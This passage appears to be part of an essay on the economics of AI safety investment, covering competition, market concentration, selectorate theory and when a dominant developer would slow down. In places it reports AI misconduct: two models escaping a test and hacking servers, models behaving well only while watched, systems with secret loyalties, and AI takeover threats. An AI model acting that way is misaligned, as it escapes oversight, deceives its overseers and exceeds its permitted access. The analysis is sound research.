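### Competition among the companies that use AI

*Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) applies this kind of economics to AI. In its economic model, one developer supplies an AI system to several competing firms, such as travel agencies that want a chatbot. The chatbot lowers the agencies' costs, but it may give a traveller bad legal advice about cancelling a booking.

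The developer first decides how much to spend on safety training. Each firm then bargains with the developer over a fee and pays for extra safety training of its own. Finally, the firms compete for customers. When an accident happens, the firm loses reputation or pays a fine. The developer bears none of these losses directly, but it can charge more for a safer model.

In a simple version of the model, a firm's cost per sale is

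*a* + *b*/(*k* + √*n*),

where *a* is the cost with a perfectly trained model, *b* measures the cost of the accidents that training can prevent, *k* is the amount of safety data the firm collects and *n* is the amount the developer collects. The square root is there because the developer's general data is less useful to a travel agency than the agency's own.

Tsoy finds that the firms spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's total profit. Safety here means the amount of useful training data behind each firm's chatbot. A safer chatbot lowers a firm's costs, which helps it take customers from the others. Those customers are a gain for the firm but not for the industry as a whole, because another firm has lost them. If the firms' products are moderately similar (0.5 on a scale from 0 for unrelated to 1 for identical), the formulas put safety 15% above the profit-maximising level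 with two firms and 53% above it with five.

Adding competitors can still make the chatbots less safe. In the same example, going from two firms to five lowers each firm's safety level by 17%, because each has fewer sales over which to recover the cost. The gap widens only because the profit-maximising level falls faster, by about 37%. With enough firms, though, the developer's spending outweighs this effect and safety rises again, because one improvement to the model then benefits many paying firms.

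The developer may spend too little on safety training, because the training helps every firm that uses the model and the fees return only part of that benefit. If the developer has half the bargaining power and charges a flat subscription, it collects about a quarter of the safety data that would maximise the industry's profit, as long as the firms still add some of their own. Charging by use makes the shortfall worse. The firms would be willing to pay for more together, but each one negotiates alone. Making the developer liable for some of the accidents the firms now pay for wouldn't help, because the developer would pass the cost back in higher fees.

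In this model, competition between travel agencies raises safety, but frontier developers correspond to the agencies' supplier. Tsoy also sketches a version with several suppliers, in which the agencies can threaten to switch. This lowers the fees but leaves spending on safety unchanged. The model therefore gives little support to the idea that having more frontier developers would make each of them more careful. It also leaves out catastrophic risks.

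### What buyers can see

Every version of the argument depends on buyers being able to recognise a safer product, which Askell and colleagues thought would be difficult. Airline passengers can't inspect the software that flies the plane, and AI models are harder to assess because even their developers can't fully explain what they do. Buyers could wait to see which models cause accidents, but that works poorly if the accidents might be irreversible.

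Even a large customer will find it hard to compare models on rare failures. Suppose one model makes a dangerous mistake once in a million tasks and another once in two million. A company that tries each on 100,000 tasks has a 90% chance of seeing no such mistake from the first model and a 95% chance of seeing none from the second. It will probably conclude that they are equally safe. If the rates were one in a hundred and one in two hundred, the company would know which to buy, because it would see about 1,000 mistakes from the first model and 500 from the second.

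Developers also have difficulty judging how dangerous their models are, and customers have even less evidence. Anthropic reported that its models now pass most quick tests of dangerous biological knowledge, so it can no longer argue strongly that the risk is low. But those tests don't show that the risk is high either, and an extensive laboratory trial didn't settle the question.

Poor information weakens the case for competition without making monopoly any better. In the standard theory, a monopolist provides the right quality to its most demanding customers and too little to the others. *Monopoly, Product Quality, and Costly Information* (2022) finds that even the most demanding customers may get too little when buyers must spend effort to learn how much quality is worth to them.

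A buyer who can see a danger may also have no reason to care about it. Askell and colleagues mention the 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagens for a possible brake fault, which endangered pedestrians and other drivers as well as the people inside. A car's owner shares that danger, but the buyer of a facial recognition system may intend to abuse it. Microsoft, which sells such systems, asked for regulation partly for that reason.

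Some customers even want fewer safeguards. According to *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the filters that stop Anthropic's models from helping with weapons sometimes block harmless requests, and customers complain and ask for exemptions. If a competitor has looser filters, those customers can switch. Competition then weakens protection against misuse, even if it reduces errors such as invented drug doses.

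The case that competition rewards safety is much stronger for everyday product failures than for loss of control. Buyers would have strong reason to care about loss of control, because they would suffer along with everyone else. But they can't observe whether a model that behaves well would still do so if it had the means to escape, and after a catastrophe it would be too late to switch. A model that a developer uses only internally has no customers to reward its safety.

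However, competition doesn't necessarily undermine safety when buyers can't judge it. Drug companies also hurry to be first, and patients can't tell whether a new drug is safe. Askell and colleagues thought drug companies most likely avoid a race to the bottom because regulation, liability and the market already make them bear more of the cost of unsafe products. Little regulation targeted AI when the paper was written.

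### When one accident hurts every company

Defenders of competition can reply that it can reward safety even if buyers don't know which model is safest. A shocking accident at one developer could frighten customers away from AI altogether, because they can't tell whether other developers are any safer. Every developer would then have a stake in its rivals' safety. This might explain why companies would share safety research while keeping their other methods secret, and it gives them a reason to support common standards.

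But it does less to increase what each company spends on its own safety. Suppose an accident would cost the industry $24 billion in lost business, shared equally among three developers, and one of them could cut the chance of it by one percentage point for $100 million. The precaution is worth $240 million to the industry but only $80 million to that developer, so the developer will not pay for it. A monopolist would pay, because it would bear the whole $24 billion loss. So if customers blame the technology, the reply supports having fewer developers.

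The result reverses if customers blame the company. Suppose the accident drives away $15 billion of business, with $12 billion going to rivals and $3 billion leaving AI altogether. The precaution is now worth $150 million to the developer, more than it costs. A monopolist would lose only the $3 billion, because its customers have no other developer to go to, so the same precaution would be worth $30 million to it. Customers are more likely to blame the company when they can see what went wrong and have reason to think another model would not have done the same.

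Having several developers can also limit the damage from a failure, whether or not it makes any of them more careful. Vipra and Korinek warn that if businesses across the economy build on one model, they all inherit its errors and weaknesses. With several models in use, a fault in one would disrupt fewer businesses, and those affected could switch to another model while the developer fixed the fault. That advantage would be smaller if the models had been trained in similar ways and shared the fault.

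## The case that power removes the pressure to be careful

A customer can switch to a safer model, an engineer can resign and a court can award damages, but these threats only matter to a developer that needs customers and engineers and has to obey courts. People who fear concentrated power expect AI to remove much of that need. A developer that behaves well today does little to reassure them, because its own systems may later replace the people who restrain it.

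*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) applies this reasoning to society as a whole. People can deliberately make companies and governments serve them by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. But according to the paper, it may matter more that these institutions can't function without workers, taxpayers and soldiers, and so have to look after them to some extent. The paper argues that we overlook this dependence because we have never seen a society without it. AI that did the same work better and more cheaply would weaken that dependence.

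When a developer loses this dependence, its own loss when something goes wrong (*d*) shrinks, while the loss to everyone else (*e*) stays the same or grows. The argument is therefore mainly about harm to others. It also describes a change over time, in which a developer stops needing its staff, then its customers and investors, and finally its government's permission.

### When AI does the research

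Leading developers still depend on the goodwill of people who understand AI. In *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, the computer scientist Konwinski recalls that Anthropic adopted a policy in 2026 that could silently worsen its model's answers to users who seemed to be training competing systems. Konwinski complains that Anthropic assumed the decision was its to make, but the company reversed course after objections from researchers who had no formal power over it.

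Staff would probably lose their influence first. A company with 2,000 researchers can't ignore 500 who threaten to resign, but if AI systems did nearly all the research, the company could let them go with little delay to its research. It would also have fewer employees who might notice a cover-up and tell a journalist.

Armies face a similar change. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* summarises *AI-Enabled Coups*, a paper by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar on how a small group could use AI to seize power. Soldiers can refuse an unlawful order, while autonomous weapons might obey anyone who controls them. The summary also warns of secret loyalties, where an AI system appears to serve the public but actually works for one person or a small group. An executive with such systems would need very few willing colleagues.

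But staff may gain influence before they lose it. While a few people remain essential, each can do more damage by leaving than one researcher among thousands could. Developers could also build AI systems that refuse some instructions. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) argues that a superintelligent system, one far more capable than people at nearly everything, would need moral or constitutional principles that override its operators' instructions, much as we want soldiers to refuse illegal orders. But a developer can retrain a model that refuses, which it can't do to an engineer.

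Competition also contributes to the loss of staff influence. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies that keep strict human oversight to fall behind those that hand more decisions to AI. A developer with a secure lead could keep people in charge for longer without being overtaken, so having fewer rivals might delay that loss of influence, even if it made customers easier to ignore.

All of this assumes that AI keeps improving. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026) criticises accounts of gradual disempowerment for taking uninterrupted progress for granted. If progress stalled when AI could do half of a developer's research, the people doing the other half would keep their bargaining power.

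### When using the model pays more than selling it

Customers lose influence when a developer can earn more by using its best model than by selling access to it. The company might design drugs, write software or trade shares with a model that nobody else has. Selling access would then help its competitors. Some staff at leading developers already favour keeping future models inside the company.

Suppose a developer's only revenue is the $30 billion a year it earns from selling access to its AI. If an accident drives away a third of that business, the developer loses a third of its revenue. If it also earns $200 billion a year from businesses it runs with its own AI, the same accident costs it about 4% of its revenue.

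Investors also lose influence once a company can pay for its own data centres, because it no longer has to convince anyone to fund it. Shareholders keep their votes, and on paper the board can still dismiss the chief executive. But Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from a group that studies the transition to advanced AI, warns that a chief executive in control of AGI might outwit the board, collude with it or start to ignore it.

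The developer would still need customers for its drugs and software. Consumer spending makes up about 70% of US GDP, according to Kulveit and colleagues, so a company can't easily become rich without selling to consumers or to firms that serve them. But those buyers would be less able to penalise the developer for carelessness. A patient who needs a drug is unlikely to refuse it because the manufacturer's AI caused an accident somewhere else.

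This also works only if the developer stays ahead. If three companies had equally good models, they would compete in drugs and software as they now compete in selling access, and their extra profits would shrink. Open-weight models are about three months behind the best public ones, so a company that stopped selling access would have to earn a lot quickly unless its private models were much further ahead.

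### When the government needs the developer

The law can still constrain a developer that no longer has to worry about its customers, but the developer may be able to influence the law. Kulveit and colleagues expect companies to use the wealth they gain from AI to shape policy and public opinion, which would help them gain still more wealth. They cite the tobacco industry's decades-long campaign to influence governments and culture. The tobacco companies did this without AI, so a developer could gain influence over its regulator long before its models could replace its staff.

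AI could also make governments less willing to regulate, even without any lobbying. Most governments depend on taxes from their citizens, which gives them a reason to educate people and keep them able to work. If AI companies paid most of the taxes instead, a government would lose less by neglecting its citizens, and a minister who ordered a company to stop training a model would be cutting the government's income.

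Writers on AI call this the "intelligence curse", after the "resource curse" of countries that depend on oil or minerals, which political scientists call rentier states. A government that earns its money from these resources has little financial reason to build schools, since educated citizens add little to its income. Kulveit and colleagues make the same comparison and add that a ruler with oil money can buy the loyalty of the army and the elite.

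The record of oil states is mixed, though. Oman and Equatorial Guinea both earned slightly more than $8,000 per person a year from natural resources between 1995 and 2014, and one autocrat had ruled each since the 1970s. In Oman, child deaths fell from 159 per thousand births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths were still 109 per thousand in 2010. Norway, which was a stable democracy with a capable civil service before it found oil, has saved more than $1.7 trillion for its citizens. Unearned income removes one reason for governments to look after people, and whether they still do depends largely on whether other reasons remain, such as elections or the fear of revolt.

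An oil field keeps its value for decades, but a rival can make an AI model obsolete within months, and this difference also helps the public. A government with ten AI companies to tax could afford to shut one down. A country whose income depends on one developer with a lasting lead would be much more like a country that depends on oil.

In the most extreme case, a developer takes control of its government instead of just influencing it. Davidson and his co-authors consider AI developers, military leaders and politicians as possible plotters. A developer might sell systems with secret loyalties to the army and the civil service, or use powerful internal models to acquire enough resources to overwhelm its opponents. *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, by the economist Carvalho (2025), treats a related outcome, in which AGI concentrates the world economy and breaks democratic institutions,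 as a tail risk (unlikely but severe).

The made-up figures below show how these changes could affect one decision. They are the developer's own costs, in billions of dollars, if an accident harmed outsiders.

| Developer's situation | Lost customers | Lost staff | Lost investment | Courts and regulators | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Needs all of them | 8 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
| AI does much of its research | 8 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 17 |
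| Earns more from using its best model than from selling it | 2 | 1 | 1 | 5 | 9 |
| Can influence or outmatch its regulator | 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The extra testing in the earlier example costs $100 million and cuts the risk of an accident by one percentage point, so it pays for itself only if an accident would cost the developer more than $10 billion. The developer therefore keeps testing after AI has taken over much of its research, but stops once it earns more from using its model than from selling it. Outside pressure can weaken for years without changing what a company does, and then a small further drop can end a precaution. A good safety record under strong pressure is poor evidence of how a developer will behave once that pressure weakens.

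### Rulers who need few supporters

Political scientists have studied a similar problem in governments. Bruce Bueno de Mesquita (not the co-author of the AGI race model), Morrow and colleagues set out what became known as selectorate theory in *Political Institutions, Policy Choice and the Survival of Leaders* (2002), and developed it in a book, *The Logic of Political Survival* (2003). The selectorate is everyone with some say in choosing the leader. The winning coalition is the smaller group whose support the leader needs, such as a few generals in a dictatorship or millions of voters in a democracy.

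A leader can reward this coalition with private goods that only its members receive, such as money and government contracts, or with public goods that benefit everyone, such as clean air or a fair legal system. Each extra supporter adds to the cost of private goods but not public goods, so a leader with few supporters does better to reward them with private goods.

Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2008), in *Political Survival and Endogenous Institutional Change*, put this into a formal model. Let *W* be the size of the winning coalition, *g* the amount of public goods and *z* the private goods that each supporter receives. A unit of public goods costs *p*, and a unit of private goods costs 1 for each supporter. In their working example, a supporter values the package at √*g* + √*z*. An extra dollar spent on public goods adds 1/(2*p*√*g*) to that value, and an extra dollar spent on private goods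 adds 1/(2*W*√*z*). The most attractive package for a given budget makes the two equal, which means that public goods receive a share of

*W*/(*W* + *p*).

If *p* is 100, a leader with 1,000 supporters should spend 91% of the budget on public goods, and a leader with ten supporters only 9%.

The model can also describe the resource curse. Public goods make citizens more productive, which raises tax revenue. Suppose each unit costs 100 but returns 60 in extra tax, for a net cost of 40. With a budget of 1,000 and ten supporters, the best package then contains five units of public goods. If the government gets its revenue from oil, or from AI that works without the citizens, public goods return no extra tax and the best package contains only 0.9 units.

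Some public goods, such as a free press and freedom of assembly, make citizens more productive but also help a leader's opponents to organise. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith found that, among countries facing revolutionary pressure, governments with income from resources or foreign aid tended to cut public goods, while those without it tended to provide more and become more democratic.

Safety for others resembles a public good, because a safeguard that stops a model from helping to make a biological weapon protects everybody, including people with no influence over the developer. The executives' winning coalition, meaning the people whose support they need to stay in power, might consist of the board, the largest investors, a few hundred engineers, the biggest customers and some officials. As that group shrinks, it becomes cheaper to keep its members happy with shares, salaries or early access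 to new models than to protect the public. A developer could also turn some kinds of safety into a private good, for example by giving its best defences against AI hacking only to its allies. Published test results help customers, but like a free press, they also give critics material to use against the developer.

The closest evidence comes from disasters. *Leader Survival and Natural Disasters* (Quiroz Flores and Smith, 2013) found that when many people die in a disaster, leaders with large coalitions face more protests and are more likely to lose power. A disaster itself threatens leaders with small coalitions, but the number of deaths makes little difference. Quiroz Flores and Smith think leaders anticipate this, which would explain why many more people die in disasters in countries with small coalitions. A developer with few backers would have a similarly weak reason to prevent deaths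 if those backers didn't mind how many outsiders an accident hurt.

The statistical evidence for the wider theory is weaker than it first looked. Clarke and Stone (2008), in *Democracy and the Logic of Political Survival*, found that the 2003 book's method attributed effects to coalition size that it shared with democracy in general. When they corrected this, 33 of the 70 results they checked lost statistical significance or changed sign. The book had linked the largest coalitions to about 13.5 extra years of life expectancy, more than four times Clarke and Stone's corrected estimate. Morrow, Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues (2008), in *Retesting Selectorate Theory*, accepted the criticism of the method but maintained, citing new tests, that coalition size still predicts the provision of public goods.

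Which side is right about the cause may not matter much for AI developers, because a dominant company would have both a small coalition and no elections. But the dispute makes it hard to say how large the effect would be, and a company, unlike a state, operates under someone else's laws.

How long leaders stay in power seems to matter less than how few people's support they need. In *Political Life Cycles*, Melnick, Smith and Bueno de Mesquita found that leaders in 165 countries from 1970 to 2019 provided fewer public goods the longer they were in office. Their measure of public goods fell by about a tenth of a standard deviation between a leader's first and tenth years. Doubling the size of the coalition a leader depends on, from 0.4 to 0.8 on a scale of 0 to 1, raised it by about two-fifths of a standard deviation. The effect of time in office was no longer statistically significant when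 they allowed for lasting differences between individual leaders.

### Fewer people to point out a mistake

Power can also make a well-meaning developer worse at judging danger. Konwinski argues that safety is "error correction", and that medicine and aviation became safer because skilled people could openly challenge assumptions and find mistakes. But in AI, universities have almost no access to the best systems, and many leading researchers work inside a few closed companies.

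If ten independent groups study a model and each has a 20% chance of finding a serious flaw, there is an 89% chance that at least one of them finds it. With only two groups, the chance is 36%. Both figures would be lower if the groups were not fully independent, for example if the ten shared the same training and assumptions or the two reported to the same manager.

When someone finds a flaw, the person in charge still has to hear about it. In the model by Melnick and colleagues, supporters act and speak as they think the leader wants, and the leader gradually replaces those she dislikes or distrusts. This behaviour is an assumption that the paper doesn't test directly, but it is easy to imagine at a company whose chief executive can dismiss anyone. A safety researcher who could find equally good work at a competitor has less to lose by delivering bad news.

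A dominant developer could hire hundreds of safety researchers, perhaps more than several struggling companies could afford, but it could also overrule all of them. In a competitive industry, an outside expert who can't stop a company may still persuade its customers to leave. When the developer no longer needs those customers, someone inside must have the authority to stop it.

80,000 Hours recommends spreading powerful AI among several groups to make power grabs harder, but notes that this also carries risks. If outside researchers can freely examine a model, criminals may be able to use it too. Developers could allow outside scrutiny with less risk of misuse by letting approved inspectors study private models, though a company that chooses its own inspectors may not choose the harshest ones.

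### What could still restrain a powerful developer

A developer that had replaced its staff and lost interest in its customers would still need chips, electricity and land, and a supplier could refuse to serve it. Forethought suggests that foreign governments could demand access to the leading model by threatening to withhold components needed to make chips.

Dependence on suppliers limits a developer's power but does little to protect the public. A chipmaker mostly wants to sell chips, and a foreign government may want the model for itself. In selectorate theory, these suppliers belong to a small winning coalition, the group whose support the developer needs, and the developer can satisfy them with money or access instead of safety for everyone.

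Governments also have armies and police. Forethought considers a private company less likely than a government project to end up ruling the world, because the company's government starts with far more force and can monitor the company or take it over. No AI developer has its own army, as the East India Company did. A developer could outmatch its government only if it gained abilities very quickly or without the government noticing.

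A government takeover wouldn't necessarily solve the problem, because the AI would then belong to an organisation with its own army and perhaps less need to explain itself. Katzke and Futerman point out that an AI system strong enough to defeat foreign militaries would also give the few people who controlled it a decisive advantage over the rest of their own country. The objection from force is therefore a strong reply to fears of an all-powerful company, but a weak one to fears of an all-powerful state project.

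A different objection is that AI endangers powerful people too. Katzke and Futerman argue that a state would risk its own survival if it lost control of a system that could overwhelm any army. A commenter in the online discussion *AI-enabled coups* adds that someone who seizes power with AI has to trust the AI, since they can't easily also use people to keep it in check. That would make it easier for the system to seize power for itself, so even an aspiring dictator has good reason to fund research on control. Rulers who expect to stay in power may also want to keep their subjects productive, as the economist Mancur Olson argued.

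Evidence from disasters partly supports this objection. In *Protecting People from Natural Disasters*, Quiroz Flores (2018) argues that leaders with large coalitions protect people better, but that autocrats also provide large-scale protection, depending on their supporters' circumstances. This suggests that a developer with few backers might still take great care over dangers that affect those backers.

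Loss of control would also endanger a developer's backers, but they can often escape harm that falls on other people, or even profit from it. Progress on control can make abuse of power easier, since people plotting a coup with AI need it to obey them reliably. A developer might therefore spend heavily on keeping its systems obedient and very little on limiting what it could order them to do.

A shared danger does not guarantee caution either. Katzke and Futerman imagine that the United States is about to build superintelligence and sees a 10% chance of losing control of it, which would threaten human survival. If it holds back, it sees a 20% chance that China will build superintelligence, and it considers Chinese dominance as bad as a loss of control. A state that cares only about its own survival goes ahead, because 10% is the smaller risk. But if China would also have a 10% chance of losing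 control, holding back would reduce humanity's risk from a loss of control from 10% to 2%.

That state has at least estimated the risk correctly. If its advisers had played down the danger and the true chance of losing control was 30%, going ahead would be the worse choice even for the state. A developer without rivals wouldn't have China as a reason to hurry, but it could still underestimate the risk, and fewer outsiders could correct it.

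## The case that powerful developers will pay for safety when it matters

A developer that underestimates a danger today may think again when its own systems start to frighten it. People who are relaxed about how little developers now spend on safety tend to rely on this. They expect a powerful developer to pay later, when it knows what it is dealing with and has far more to spend. Their argument has four premises:

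1. The danger will become visible before it becomes catastrophic.
2. Developers will then have strong reasons to act.
3. They will have enough money, time and AI labour (AI systems that can do research) to act on those reasons.
4. Researchers can solve the problem in the time that is left.

The conclusion depends on all four premises. Someone who gives each premise an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should be only 41% confident that all four are true.

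Waiting has advantages, because researchers who try to make a future system safe have to guess how it will work, and some of their guesses will be wrong. Rohin Shah, who leads AGI safety and alignment at Google DeepMind, gave an example in a December 2025 interview with Wiblin. A few years earlier, safety researchers liked the idea of adding papers on alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their developers intend) to a model's training data, so that the model could help with their research. Opinion has since moved towards filtering those papers out, because a model might imitate the malicious AI they describe or learn how to evade the safeguards. A company that had promised to add them would now be committed to a bad policy.

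### Society's demand for proof

Leopold Aschenbrenner's essay *Want to win the AGI race?* (2023) defends the second premise to readers who care more about winning than about safety. He argued that they should still invest heavily in alignment, because nobody would let them deploy a system that experts thought had a 10% chance of destroying humanity. The "binding constraint" on deploying AGI could then be the developer's ability to show that it was safe.

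His main comparison is with covid. In February 2020 he and others despaired that society was ignoring the virus, and a few weeks later America was in lockdown. He expected the reaction to AI to be just as intense and probably just as clumsy. A clumsy reaction might even help his argument, since an overcautious public would make convincing evidence of safety more valuable. The argument also doesn't depend on fear of extinction, because businesses won't hand their work to a system that might break the law.

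Even an uncertain public reaction can give a developer a large financial incentive to solve alignment. If a product would be worth $1 trillion and there is a 50% chance that nobody will allow its release without a solution to alignment, the solution is worth up to $500 billion to the developer.

This is a good argument about public releases, but it is much weaker for a model that a company uses only for its own research, because the company can do that without customers and, under most current rules, without permission. Aschenbrenner counted on journalists, employees, boards and governments to insist on safety, and a dominant developer may have less to fear from all of them. He also conceded that society's response might be totally ineffectual.

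A developer could also satisfy the public without solving the problem. Aschenbrenner wanted a solution so clear that experts would agree it worked, but their agreement would mean less if most of them worked for the developer. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025) found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have far more citations for work on AI safety and reliability than any major American university in the study. In a footnote, Aschenbrenner wondered whether valuable alignment techniques would become trade secrets. If they did, a company in second place would have to run its systems without them, and outside researchers couldn't check whether they worked.

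### A ruler who expects to stay

Even a developer that answered to nobody might look after what it owned. Olson (1993) took up this idea in *Dictatorship, Democracy, and Development* from a monarchist in a poor Italian village, who thought a king would fix his country's problems because he owned it, as a homeowner fixes faulty wiring.

Olson compared two kinds of bandit. A roving bandit takes everything he can carry, because the next bandit will take anything he leaves. A bandit who settles down and keeps the others out does better to take only part of what people produce each year, so that they keep producing, and he also gains from protecting them. In China in the 1920s, the warlord Feng Yu-hsiang taxed his subjects heavily but suppressed other bandits, and most people in his territory apparently preferred him to roving bandits.

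How much a settled ruler spends on his subjects depends on his share of the benefit. Suppose he collects a third of any increase in national income. He will pay for roads, courts and policing until the last dollar he spends adds three dollars to that income, because he then gets one dollar back. He would lose money by spending more, even though society would still gain. If he collected half, he would stop when the last dollar added two dollars to national income, and if he collected 1%, he would stop when it added a hundred.

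A developer in a close race has some of the roving bandit's incentives, since a rival may take whatever it gives up by being careful. A developer with no rivals is more like the settled ruler. If it expected to earn a third of the world's income, it would have a strong reason to prevent disasters anywhere, but if it expected only 1%, it would turn down any precaution that brought the world less than $100 for each dollar it spent.

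The ruler also has to expect to keep his position. Olson pointed out that a ruler who cares only about the next year gains by seizing any property worth more than that year's tax on it, and so behaves like a roving bandit again. Executives who expected a rival to overtake them, or the government to take over their company, would have a similar reason to care less about the future.

Promises don't solve this. A ruler would often benefit if people believed he would respect their property, but they can't rely on his word because no judge can overrule him. Similarly, people couldn't rely on a developer's promise to spend money on safety in the future if no court could restrain that developer.

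Some rulers with long horizons still did enormous damage. In Marginal Revolution's *Are stationary bandits better?* (2006), the economist Tyler Cowen objected that settled rulers such as Stalin and Mao did not behave like profit maximisers. Olson partly allowed for this, because he thought the main harms of autocracy came from rulers' appetite for military power, prestige and territory. An executive who badly wanted to be the first to build superintelligence might likewise accept a risk that a careful owner would refuse.

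Olson's ruler protects his subjects because they produce the income he taxes. A developer whose AI did most of the work would want to protect its data centres and staff, but would have less reason to protect everybody else.

### How long a sole developer would wait

Suppose a developer without rivals owns a business worth $2 trillion, and losing control of its AI would destroy that business. Each month of delay costs the developer $5 billion. Waiting another month is worthwhile only if it cuts the risk of losing control by at least 0.25 percentage points, because 0.25% of $2 trillion is $5 billion.

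Society has more to lose than the developer. Suppose a catastrophe would cost society $200 trillion, and a month of delay costs it $50 billion because people wait longer for new medicines and cheaper services. Society should wait as long as another month cuts the risk by at least 0.025 percentage points. That threshold is a tenth of the developer's, because a catastrophe would cost society a hundred times as much as it would cost the developer, while delay costs society ten times as much.

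If the risk starts at 10% and each month of safety work removes a tenth of what remains, the first month cuts it by 1 percentage point, the second by 0.9, and so on. The table also includes a developer that has a close rival and loses $25 billion for each month of delay.

| Who decides | Smallest monthly cut in risk worth waiting for | Months of waiting | Risk left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer with a close rival | 1.25 points | 0 | 10% |
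| Sole developer | 0.25 points | 14 | 2.3% |
| Society | 0.025 points | 36 | 0.2% |

Removing the rival eliminates more than three quarters of the risk in this example, which is a strong point in favour of concentration. But the developer still stops 22 months too early. Those months would cost society $1.1 trillion but prevent expected losses of about $4.1 trillion. The externality remains because the developer counts only its own $2 trillion, however few competitors it has.

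The same gap exists in the race model described earlier, where a single lab also waits until another month of delay would reduce the hazard by only 0.25 points. Gan notes that even the best outcome for all the labs together doesn't account for consumers or any losses beyond the labs' own stakes.

If anything, $200 trillion understates society's stake. In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, Jones (2025) uses economists' usual value of a life, which implies that avoiding a 1% risk of death is worth about $100,000 per person. At that rate, the lives of all of the roughly 340 million Americans would be worth about $3,400 trillion. Jones finds that spending at least 1% of GDP a year on reducing AI risk is justified in most of the cases he considers, even if future generations are given no weight.

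The estimate that the developer has $2 trillion at stake may also be too low, since its executives would lose their lives as well as their shares. If they valued their own survival at another $2 trillion, the developer would wait 20 months and leave a risk of 1.2%. A developer that thought it had a 50% chance of losing its position anyway would have only an expected $1 trillion at stake, so it would wait seven months and leave a risk of 4.8%.

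Mistaken beliefs can matter more than either of these. If the executives thought the initial risk was 1% instead of 10%, they would expect the first month to cut it by only 0.1 points, and they wouldn't wait at all.

The calculation is also very different when the harm falls on others. If terrorists used a model to make a weapon, and the developer expected to lose only $20 billion, a month of delay would have to cut the risk by 25 percentage points to justify its cost to the developer. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* notes that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace to their source. The developer's expected loss from such harms could be close to zero.

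If an accident turned the public against AI, a sole developer would at least bear the industry's whole loss. With several developers, most of that loss would fall on the careless company's competitors, as *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) warns.

### Will the danger be visible?

Shah told Wiblin that he expects safety problems to show up before they become disasters, mainly because AI capabilities have improved fairly smoothly. Many current models also write out their reasoning before they answer, which lets developers watch for bad intentions. Shah's median estimate is that this monitoring will remain useful for another four or five years, though others expect it to stop working within a year or two.

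Events have partly supported this view. In July 2026, after two OpenAI models escaped from a test and hacked into Hugging Face's servers, Toner (2026), a former member of OpenAI's board, called the incident the first cyberattack that AI had conceived, designed and carried out. The danger was obvious but had not yet become a catastrophe.

But a model's abilities are easier to predict than its behaviour. Shah thinks a model's tendency to misbehave could change a good deal between versions, because it depends on small details of training. Measuring abilities is also getting harder. Axios' *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (2026) reported that researchers who evaluate frontier models were struggling with the pace of development and the soaring cost of computing power.

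Whether visible danger leads to enough spending on safety is a separate question. An argument put to funders of safety research in September 2026 is that two forces hold this spending near a particular level. The first is commercial. Safety work improves a company's reputation and helps it avoid lawsuits and regulation, so the company spends on it until another dollar would earn more in capability research. If a charity pays for safety work that the company would have done anyway, the company can spend less.

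The second force comes from warning signs. A visible failure worries companies, governments and the public, who respond with more safety work. When that work prevents further failures, people relax and spending falls again. Over time, spending still rises as AI becomes more dangerous and failures become more frequent, although it may rise late and in jumps. On this account, the Hugging Face attack happened because OpenAI's safety effort had fallen behind its models, and the attack then led to more spending.

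This feedback depends on the failures people see, which may be a poor guide to how safe the systems are. A model that had learned to behave well whenever someone was watching would produce few warning signs, so developers might spend less on safety just as the danger grew.

Until AI is capable of taking over, a company that spends too little on safety survives the consequences and can learn from them. If an AI system could defeat every safeguard the company had, the first serious failure might be a takeover, and it would be too late to spend more.

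There may be a period in between, when an AI system could take over if the company had no safeguards but can't get past the ones it has. Most warning signs would then be attempts that the company caught internally. If there were several developers, one might publish an incident that another would have hidden, but outsiders watching a single developer that kept its best models to itself would see only what it chose to show them.

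The September argument also implies that companies might hold back some safeguards until AI is nearly able to take over, because preventing small public failures may delay the alarm that would lead to stricter rules. That would be dangerous, since nobody knows when AI will reach that point.

### Money, time and AI labour

Concentration helps most with the third premise. Shah argues that practical alignment research looks very similar to capability research, since both consist largely of machine learning experiments. AI that greatly speeds up capability research should therefore speed up alignment research too, if the developer is willing to devote computing power to it. A developer with no rival close behind could be more willing to do so.

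But money doesn't remove every obstacle. Shah said that a model like Google's Gemini has to meet perhaps a hundred requirements at once, from following instructions to speaking many languages, and a change that improves safety can unexpectedly damage something else. His team usually knows what it wants to do but can make only a few changes at a time. He advises outsiders to treat companies as "apathetic", meaning that they care about safety but need someone to show them exactly what to change and why it won't break anything. Filters outside the model are quicker to update, but they can't fix every problem.

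He is also less hopeful about governance than about technical research, because governance requires different skills and the people who do it may not want to hand their work to AI. A developer's research could then speed up tenfold while regulators worked at their old pace.

In Gan's race model, extra time reduces risk more than extra computing power for safety does. When Gan raised the share of computing power that goes to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk for three racing labs fell only from 75% to 54%, because the labs offset part of the benefit by going faster. Under a common rule, which gives the same result as a single lab, the same increase lowered the risk from 6% to 4%.

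A developer that waits for clear danger may have little time left. In the model, a full-speed takeoff lasts 18 months. The first half of the capability gain takes about 15 months, while the second half takes about three and carries three quarters of the total hazard. This pattern comes from the model's assumptions, chiefly that better AI speeds up research and that danger rises steeply with capability. Shah expects takeoff to take years, but if it took months, the developer would need to have decided in advance to slow down.

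Economists disagree about whether safety spending should come early or late. Models of economic growth by Jones and by Aschenbrenner support waiting. As people get richer, an extra dollar of consumption adds less to their welfare, so they put more of their resources into staying alive.

Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, reaches the opposite conclusion for a developer in a takeoff. Safety knowledge reduces the danger at every later stage, so it helps more the earlier it is gained. In Gan's main example, moving computing power from customers to safety research, with more of it moved early, cuts the chance of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. If the initial risk is 25%, it falls to 14%. Capability research doesn't slow down, and customers give up services worth 11.5% of what they would have received during the takeoff.

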